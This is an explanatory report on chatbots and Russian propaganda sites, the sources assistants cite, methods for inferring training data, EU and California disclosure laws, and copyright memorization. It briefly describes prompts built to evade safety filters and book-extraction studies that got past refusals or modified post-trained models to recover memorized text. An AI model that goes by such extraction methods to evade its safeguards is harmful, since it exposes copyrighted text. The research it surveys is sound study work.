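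NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network had spread, with no broader questions to lower the average. Alyukov and colleagues also argue that NewsGuard's prompts were obscure and designed to evade safety filters, that it did not publish all of them, and that its count included some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. The wording of their own prompts may have lowered the rate they found, since asking for a yes or no with sources makes a chatbot more likely to check the claim. A user who already believes the story would probably ask why it happened. Neither percentage shows how often ordinary users meet Russian propaganda, because neither team sampled ordinary questions.

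The researchers attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", topics on which reliable coverage is scarce. They reason that if grooming had worked broadly, the links would have appeared for all types of question, but they appeared only where little else was available. The false claims also had little to do with the links. Gemini produced about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim without ever linking to Pravda, and only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used the links to support a false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda site as part of a set of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

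This evidence suggests that the network has not changed chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence against grooming in general, because a propagandist's pages would have the most effect where no other pages cover the subject. Inventing a story creates such a gap, since no reporter will have covered it yet. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that some of these campaigns exploit such gaps deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but note that the network republishes almost everything, whether or not Western media cover it, which does not look like careful targeting. They also describe their study as preliminary.

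Later evidence also suggests that coverage matters. In a working paper, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93 percent of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of the others (reported in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots fully debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and Abu-Fadel reports that they failed to challenge the story at all in only 12 of 180 answers. The remaining answers were muddled. The failure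 rate is 7 percent, or about 25 percent if the muddled answers count as failures.

Ordinary search results did worse. In 18 of 120 searches, the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links, and Bing's failed most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context. The test was only in English, which may matter because Russian propaganda circulates in many languages.

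Blocking known Pravda addresses does not keep out all of the network's material, because it also appears on other sites. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, although Alyukov's team still counted Pravda links in April, which suggests that it had not stopped entirely. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources, so the network's claims could reach a chatbot as Wikipedia content.

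### Which sources assistants cite

Sites with hidden political ties are a domestic problem too. In a September 2026 audit, NewsGuard put election questions to seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells reliability labels for news sites, but the near-total lack of warnings is hard to dismiss.

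Most data on which sites chatbots cite comes from marketing firms, and citation patterns change quickly. Seer Interactive analyzed more than 2 million ChatGPT citations from November 2025 to February 2026 and found that 16.6 percent went to pages with "best" or "top" in the address, mostly lists of recommended products or services. Citations of these pages fell by 30 percent between December and January, while Wikipedia and Reddit gained.

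A few months later, Wikipedia's share of citations across five AI services fell from 0.52 percent in March 2026 to 0.27 percent in April and did not recover, according to Limy, which tracks citations for 977 business accounts. In OpenAI's answers, the share fell from 5.32 percent at the start of the tracking period to 0.29 percent at the end. Firms like Limy mostly track questions that matter to businesses, so Wikipedia's share is probably higher for questions about history or science. A drop that large in one month suggests that a company changed its search system, because people's questions rarely change that fast.

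Assistants also cite encyclopedia articles that a model wrote. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is written by xAI's Grok model. The marketing firm Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9 percent, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia*. Storyboard18 reports that Ahrefs also found it in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Copilot answers and two Perplexity answers, and that another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations at only 0.01 to 0.02 percent a day.

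The two ChatGPT figures differ partly because one is a share of answers and Profound's is a share of citations. If a typical answer had ten citations, 1.9 percent of answers would be about 0.19 percent of citations, still roughly ten times Profound's figure. Differences between the firms' prompts probably explain much of the remaining gap. Grokipedia is a minor source by either measure, though Profound's estimate had risen steadily since mid-November.

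When a chatbot cites Grokipedia, the effect on accuracy depends on the article. Researchers in Dublin compared nearly 18,000 of the most-edited English Wikipedia pages with Grokipedia's articles on the same topics. Many were very similar, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning, according to Trinity College Dublin. If Grok repeated an outdated drug dose in a Grokipedia article, another chatbot could fetch that article and present the old dose with a citation.

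## How to find out what a model was trained on

A chatbot can link to a web page it cites but not to its training data, so an author who wants to know whether a developer used her book has to look for indirect evidence. She can check the records that dataset makers and websites keep, or run statistical tests on the model. Since 2026, she has also been able to read the disclosures that the European Union and California require from developers.

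### Licenses, scores and server logs

Developers take many of their post-training examples from datasets published by others, each of which should come with a license. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) reports an audit by legal and AI specialists of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections, which experts had picked because AI developers use them widely. Annotators recorded each dataset's contents, origins and terms of use. On popular hosting sites, the team found that more than 70 percent of licenses were missing and that error rates were above 50 percent.

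A dataset's listed license can become inaccurate as people reuse and repackage the data. One person might collect forum answers, another translate them, and a third upload the translations in a larger bundle, choosing a license from a menu without checking what the forum allowed. The audit also found that dataset makers increasingly use licenses written for software, which usually don't mention training a model on text.

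The team also released a tool, the Data Provenance Explorer, that filters datasets and generates a card describing where each one came from. This helps a developer who is choosing data but is of little use to someone who has only the finished model. The audit covered post-training datasets, not the web crawls that supply most of the training text.

Companies have been disclosing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) scored AI developers on how much they reveal, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes in the index, which added indicators, some of them about data acquisition, and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies were most secretive about subjects including training data, computing power and how people use the finished models.

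Website owners can check their server logs for visits from AI companies' crawlers. Anthropic says in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* that site operators can easily see when its crawler has visited. The crawler would appear in the log as ClaudeBot, and OpenAI's as GPTBot. A visit proves that the company fetched the page, though a filter may have discarded it afterwards. If there was no visit, the developer could still have taken the page from Common Crawl. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses it has copied, so the owner can check whether the page is there.

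### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues set out the basic version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They could only send inputs to a model and see its predictions, so they trained a second model to recognize how those predictions differed between examples the first model had trained on and examples it hadn't. The method worked on models they had built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One dataset contained hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal that the person had been a patient.

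A natural clue to whether a language model was trained on a text is its loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts that text. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard disclaimer has a low loss even if that particular page was never in the training data, and a poem that was in the data may still have a high loss.

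The strongest tests therefore estimate how well the model should predict the text if the text were new. The tester trains many reference models on similar data, some with the text and some without, and compares the target model with both groups. In a simplified form of one such test, LiRA, the tester fits a bell curve to the losses of each group and computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)},$$

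where $\ell$ is the target model's loss on the text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the losses in each group. Suppose that models trained with an article have an average loss of 2.9 per token, models trained without it average 3.0, and both groups have a spread of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.85, the ratio is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$. A loss that low is 2.7 times as likely if the article was in the training data, which is some evidence but not much.

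Training the reference models takes a lot of computation, so most earlier research used weaker tests or very small models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA to models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens from C4. The test could succeed, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen member of the training data above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

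These conditions were favorable, because Hayes and colleagues knew what was in the corpus and could train comparable models. Someone testing GPT-6 Astra has neither advantage, and its training text is hundreds of times as large. Chatbot companies also often withhold the token probabilities needed to compute a loss.

An AUC doesn't tell an author what a positive result for her own article means. Suppose a test flags 5 percent of the texts that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1 percent of those that weren't. A publisher runs it on 1,000 articles, of which 500 were in the data. It flags 25 of those 500 and 5 of the others, so a flagged article has a 25 in 30 chance, or about 83 percent, of having been in the data. If only 100 of the 1,000 were in the data, the test flags 5 of them and 9 of the other 900, and the chance falls to 5 in 14, or about 36 percent. In general, if a share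 $\pi$ of the candidates were in the data, and the test flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest,

$$P(\text{in the data} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A negative result is almost no evidence that an article was absent from the training data. In the first case, 475 of the 970 unflagged articles (49 percent) were in the data, compared with 50 percent before the test.

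The records described above are therefore useful even to someone who plans to run a test, because they help to estimate $\pi$. If Common Crawl has copied a publisher's articles many times and the developer uses Common Crawl, $\pi$ is probably high. A publisher can also pool the results for many articles. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test should flag about 10 of 1,000 articles even if none were in the data, so 50 flags would be very hard to explain by chance. This holds only if that rate applies to the publisher's articles.

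### Why these tests fall short of proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that nobody outside the company can know how often a test for training data gives a false positive. To convince a court, an author would have to show that her result would be unlikely if the model had not been trained on her work. She would need to run the test on otherwise identical models trained without the work, or on similar texts that the model has definitely not seen. Retraining a large model is too expensive, and outsiders don't know which texts it has seen.

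Articles published after the model's knowledge cutoff can be a misleading substitute. They can't have been in the training data, but they mention new people and events, so the model would predict them badly in any case. A test might then seem to separate members from non-members when it is really separating old articles from new ones. In the pooled example, the publisher may have measured its 1 percent false-positive rate on this year's articles. If the rate is 5 percent for older articles that the model never saw, chance alone would produce about 50 flags out of 1,000.

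Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag texts or records that closely resemble training data but were not part of it. In their example, an auditor uses a test to convince a judge that a company trained on sensitive data without permission. The company then runs the same test on near copies of that data, and the number of false alarms discredits the auditor. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorized, but cannot reliably show which one was in the training set.

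Many news outlets carry versions of the same agency report. A test for whether a text was in the training data could therefore flag the version on one newspaper's site, even if the model learned the story from another newspaper that had licensed its archive to the developer. A false alarm like this is not evidence that the developer copied the flagged version, which its copyright owner would need to show.

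Zhang and colleagues describe three approaches that avoid this objection, which concerns tests on ordinary text. One is to plant a canary, a random string added only for the test. A publisher could choose one string at random from 1,000 candidates, put it on its pages and keep the other 999 private. After a new model comes out, the publisher computes the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never saw the pages, the planted string has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. More generally, its chance of being among the $k$ lowest losses out of $N$ strings is $k/N$. The publisher knows this false-positive rate because it chose the string at random, and it doesn't need to know anything else about the training data.

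One way to find out whether a model was trained on a text is to watermark the text, by making random choices in its wording that readers won't notice and checking later whether the model has picked them up. Another is to get the model to reproduce a passage from the text that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance, but this works only if the model has memorized the passage.

A canary or watermark has to be in place before the crawler arrives, so neither can help the author of a book that someone copied years ago. A developer's text extraction or filters could also remove a canary, and a model that saw the string only once might not learn it. Canaries still seem the most practical option for a publisher that puts out hundreds of new pages a week, if the developer releases token probabilities.

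### Searching an open corpus

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can check directly what a model was trained on. *OLMoTrace* lets users of Ai2's open models search that data for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes how the search works. The program splits the answer into tokens and, from each token that starts a word, finds the longest run of text that also appears in the training data. It then adjusts the ends so that no run cuts a word in half, and discards any run that lies inside a longer one.

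The search is fast because the corpus is indexed with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The tool can look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, halving the remaining range at each step. With 4 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps. The tool then ranks the documents that contain the matching runs by how well their keywords fit.

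The survey's example is an answer about the singer Celine Dion. The matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "performing at a young age and gained". The first phrase is quite specific, but the second could come from an article about almost any singer, actor or violinist, so a document containing it may have nothing to do with Dion. The survey describes the tool as linking output directly to the training corpus, which is fair as long as "linking" means only that the same words appear in both.

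A passage in the training data can match a model's answer without having caused it. A passage caused the answer if the model would have answered differently without it, and for common facts this is rarely true of any single page. If a model gives 2.4 milligrams as the maximum dose of Wegovy, thousands of pages may contain a matching phrase, and deleting any one of them would not change the answer. An answer can also be wrong even if every phrase in it has a match. For example, a model might combine a true phrase about the 7.2 milligram dose with a true phrase about who may take the drug in another country.

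Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether code could be traced after its identifiers, the names of variables and functions, were changed. OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how high the true source appears in the results, was 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than the rival's. Each renamed identifier breaks the match and leaves short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Paraphrasing would probably have the same effect on prose.

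Influence estimates, which approximate how much a training passage changed the model's loss on an answer, address the question of cause more directly. To test them, researchers need cases in which they know what taught the model a fact. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a faster way to compute the estimates, uses such a test. The researchers continue a pretrained model's training on a set of abstracts, hiding words for it to fill in, and then look for questions that it answers correctly only after this training. The abstracts must have taught it those facts, and a tracing method has to find which abstracts did.

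However, the test credits a method for finding abstracts that express a fact, but the model may have learned the fact from other abstracts. For example, a model could learn that a college is in the United States from an abstract that says it is in Minnesota, and a method that identified this abstract might get no credit. Chang and colleagues found the same mismatch when they compared influence estimates with keyword search.

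Influence estimates require both the model's weights and its training data. Outsiders have neither for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they depend on what the developers disclose.

### The EU's summary of training content

The AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their models' training content since August 2, 2025, a year before enforcement began. The requirement also covers models released free of charge. The European Commission says the summaries are meant to help copyright owners and others exercise their rights, but it also wants to protect trade secrets, and the form for the summaries is a compromise between the two.

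The form has three sections, covering general information about the model, its data sources, and data processing, such as how the developer handles opt-outs. It covers every stage of training, but the developer doesn't have to disclose the pages a chatbot retrieves while answering unless the model also learns from them. Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so one corpus in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of another. Developers don't have to give the proportions of different sources, list individual works or name the publishers that have licensed material to them.

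The list of crawled websites would be the most useful item for a copyright owner. A footnote in the Commission's notice requires the domain names that make up the top 10 percent by amount of content, or for small companies the top 5 percent or top 1,000. The main text, however, calls for a summary in "summarised narrative form". MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of the rule. The footnote could require very long lists, since the latest Common Crawl release covers 34.2 million registered domains and a tenth of that is 3.4 million. Developers have listed categories of sites instead. The stricter reading seems better because the footnote gives "example.com" as an illustration, but the notice's wording gives companies an argument against it.

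The duty had little effect until enforcement approached. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*, in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any summaries in March 2026. At most, companies had published a paragraph or two alongside other model documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's models. By August 7, five days after enforcement began, the AIAL had found 39 summaries, and its list has since grown to 80. Developers have until 2027 to publish summaries for some models that were on the market before the duty began.

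The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can now inspect a model and restrict its access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is also investigating whether companies have complied with the summary requirement, according to a Euractiv report that AIAL cites. The investigation may lead to fuller summaries, but an author won't learn from it whether a company used her book, because the office does not check individual works.

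### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets before they offer a system to Californians, and it applies to systems released since the start of 2022 (California Civil Code section 3111). The summary has to cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether any of it is under copyright. The law sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably sue under its Unfair Competition Law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

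OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in one short page. It says the datasets contain "trillions of tokens" and include both public domain data and data that may be under copyright. It also says that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. The second date can't refer to its earliest models, since it released the first GPT model in 2018. The dates are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's EU summary, which puts the start of its crawled data in 2013, before the company existed. The explanation may be simple, such as older archives or a narrower definition of "our systems", but readers have to guess it.

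The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the state accepts disclosures this short, they could become the standard.

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) sets out its two main arguments. The company says that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that forcing it to disclose trade secrets violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without compensation. xAI compares its choice of data to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare the summary to an ingredient label, according to Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*.

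On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on November 18. As of November 28, the court had not ruled and the law remained in force, according to Popular AI.

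The result may depend on how strictly the court reviews the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Lawfare points out that the choice of standard will also affect other AI transparency laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often defends free speech claims, supports transparency in this case. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control information about systems that shape public debate, and that disclosure laws can loosen that control.

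xAI's claim that even a partial account of its sources would help competitors is harder to accept now that it has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, reports that it puts the model in the largest size range for text, images, audio and video and reports using all six categories of source on the form. The company could reply that California's wording might require more than this. The state says it won't, because the law calls only for high-level descriptions. That is a good defense against the trade-secret claim, but it also means that the law offers authors less. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

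### What two published summaries reveal

The EU form lets readers compare developers, at least roughly. These are some of the answers for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with the grades AIAL gave each summary.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Other material | Images, audio, video | Images |
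| Latest data collected | August 6, 2026 | July 2026 |
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Private datasets from other third parties | Yes, none named | Yes, none named |
| Crawled websites | Categories only | Categories, plus endings such as .com and .org |
| User interactions with the model | No | Yes |
| User data from other products | Yes, including ChatGPT | Yes |
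| AIAL grade for transparency | C+ | C |
| AIAL grade for usefulness | D+ | D+ |

OpenAI may train on people's chats unless they opt out, but a reader who stopped at its first answer about user data could miss this. It ticked "No" for interactions with the AI model and then "Yes" for its other products, where it lists ChatGPT. Anthropic answered yes to both questions and added that it may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased models.

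A Washington Examiner reporter who wanted to know whether these models were trained on her article about Wegovy could check whether Common Crawl, which both developers use, had copied it. Both developers also name their crawlers, so her newspaper could search its logs for them and block them in future. She couldn't find out which Common Crawl releases the developers used, or whether the article survived filtering and the removal of duplicates. This evidence would justify asking the companies whether they used the article, but it wouldn't prove much in court.

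A copyright owner who asks whether her work was used would learn more from a direct answer than from a longer summary. The European Commission recommends that developers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they have scraped a particular website for training, but the recommendation is voluntary and neither summary mentions such a service. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel urged California lawmakers not to make companies tell copyright owners whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Authors can learn more through a lawsuit, but even then disclosure may be incomplete. A judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only the nine magazine issues it disclosed, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

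The Swiss AI Initiative's open model Apertus shows that a developer can fill in the form properly. AIAL gave its summary an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and found it next to the model on Hugging Face instead of on a help page. EPFL's *Apertus*, an announcement from one of the Swiss universities behind the model, says that the developers used only publicly available data and applied websites' opt-outs retroactively, so that an objection also removes older copies. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* initially gave the summary for version 1.5 only a C and a C+, with scores close to zero for most of the items on crawled data, but the grades have since risen to B+ and A+. Public institutions, however, have less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to hide their sources from competitors.

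Ordinary users can learn from these summaries whether a company may train on their conversations, but they learn much less about the accuracy of an answer. Someone who wants to know why ChatGPT gave an outdated dose for Wegovy won't find which medical sources OpenAI used, how much weight they had or how recent they were. If the dose came from a web search, the summaries don't cover it.

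## How much copyrighted text a model stores

Even if a developer's disclosures don't show whether it used a book, the book's author may find evidence in the model if it can reproduce long passages. Researchers call this ability memorization, and most of them count near copies, with a few words changed, as well as exact ones. Extraction is when the model actually outputs the passage. A model can memorize a passage that users never see, so a court deciding what a model contains can reach different answers depending on whether it considers memorization or extraction.

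### The probability of a passage

The usual test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a book and asks how likely the model is to continue the first 50 with exactly the other 50. Anyone who has the weights can calculate this without generating any text. If the model gives probability $p_t$ to the correct token at position $t$, given everything before it, the probability of the whole continuation is

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}.$$

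The probability that a model produces a 50-token passage word for word is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token. This equals $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the total training loss on those tokens. A model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would produce the passage about once in 200 tries, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. To produce it half the time, the model would need to give each correct token an average probability of $0.5^{1/50} \approx 0.986$. Ordinary prose is not that predictable, so a probability that high almost always means that the model has memorized the text.

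Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extractable if the probability of a model generating it was at least 0.1 percent, which takes an average of about 0.87 per token. To check that such probabilities couldn't arise by chance, they ran the test on books published after the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 models ended. In one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

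### Books in downloadable models

The team then tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train Llama. They moved through the text ten characters at a time and calculated each book's coverage, which is the share of the text that falls in at least one 50-token passage above a chosen probability. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

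| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

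Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. On randomly chosen passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B passed the test only about 0.6 percent of the time. That average conceals the fact that the model had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Defendants cite low averages like this when they call memorization a rare bug. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book. Models of similar size also memorized different amounts of the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1 percent threshold was 49.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent for DeepSeek's 67B model.

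These figures are lower bounds. A more thorough version of the test raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent. Exact matching also misses copies that differ only by a space or a comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted continuations within five token changes of the original. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 4,324 passages passed this looser test, and exact matching would have missed 1,606 of them.

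### Books in commercial assistants

Outsiders can measure only the text that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book.

Researchers recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent, or about 3,200 words, from GPT-4.1. The longest passage, from Gemini, had 9,070 words. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two books in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, and none of the four models produced any of *The Duchess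 War*, a romance novel. They also produced none of a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, as expected if the method detects memorization and not skilled guessing.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these results, because they used different settings for each one and mainly report the single run that yielded the most text. GPT-4.1 may store far more of *Harry Potter* than it output, since its runs always ended in a refusal and a more persistent procedure recovered more text. All four models are more than a year old, and the results don't apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

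### A disputed figure of 90 percent

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of 81 books, that modified versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of the text of copyrighted books. Their measure counts every run of five or more words that appears in both the book and the model's output, and adds up the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt.

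In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) rejects this measure. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a good model will often write a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorized it. The procedure also gave the models summaries of the passages, from which they could have pieced together some of the matches. In 24 of the 243 results, the claimed coverage was 20 to 51 percent, although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. Cooper published the criticism after people planning copyright lawsuits asked about citing the figure.

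Another measurement supports the objection that short matches can overstate memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Ai2's OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on comparable passages written later. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the later ones, which it had never seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore due to the text being predictable. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 percent.

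The current version of Liu and colleagues' paper breaks the coverage down by the length of the matching runs. In the larger of its two main experiments, models covered 48.5 percent of a book on average, but more than three-quarters of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6 percent in runs of 50 or more. Counting only runs of 50 or more words, the average falls to roughly 3 percent of a book. There are exceptions. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of that length. The long runs are sound evidence of memorization, as Cooper accepts, but the headline figure doesn't measure how much of a typical book a model stores.

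### What raises and lowers memorization

Repetition in the training data is one cause. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still reproduce four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama, that probably appeared many times elsewhere in the training data. People also quote, excerpt and copy popular novels, which probably explains much of the gap between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*.

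Larger models memorize more. The number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion, an eighteenfold increase for ten times the weights. Each generation of Llama has also generally memorized more from particular books than the previous generation did at a similar size.

Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training, although a page may still appear once in every crawl release. Post-training and output filters mainly reduce what users see, and filters don't change the model's weights at all. In Liu and colleagues' tests on 81 books, an unmodified GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words of the original. The researchers also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The pretrained version reproduced a great deal of the books and the post-trained version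 very little, but most of the text came back after they modified the post-trained version. This comparison uses the disputed measure, but it suggests that post-training had left the passages in the weights.

### Text that is stored but out of reach

How much text a model is said to store also depends on how difficult extraction is allowed to be. Cooper and colleagues paired four books that Meta had used in training with later books by the same authors. After removing quotations from older works, they took the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage of the later book as the threshold for the earlier one. They counted any passage of the earlier book that scored above this threshold as memorized. The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, far below the 0.1 percent used in the earlier test.

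By this standard the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Much of this text would never appear in practice. If a passage has probability $p$ of appearing on each attempt, someone needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. For $p = 10^{-21}$ that is $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word, or 18.7 percent with small changes.

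The larger percentages depend on how well each pair of books matches, since a later novel in a less predictable style would give a lower threshold. The smaller percentages depend less on the pairing, because the 100,000-attempt limit corresponds to a probability many orders of magnitude above any of the thresholds.

### Whether the model is itself a copy

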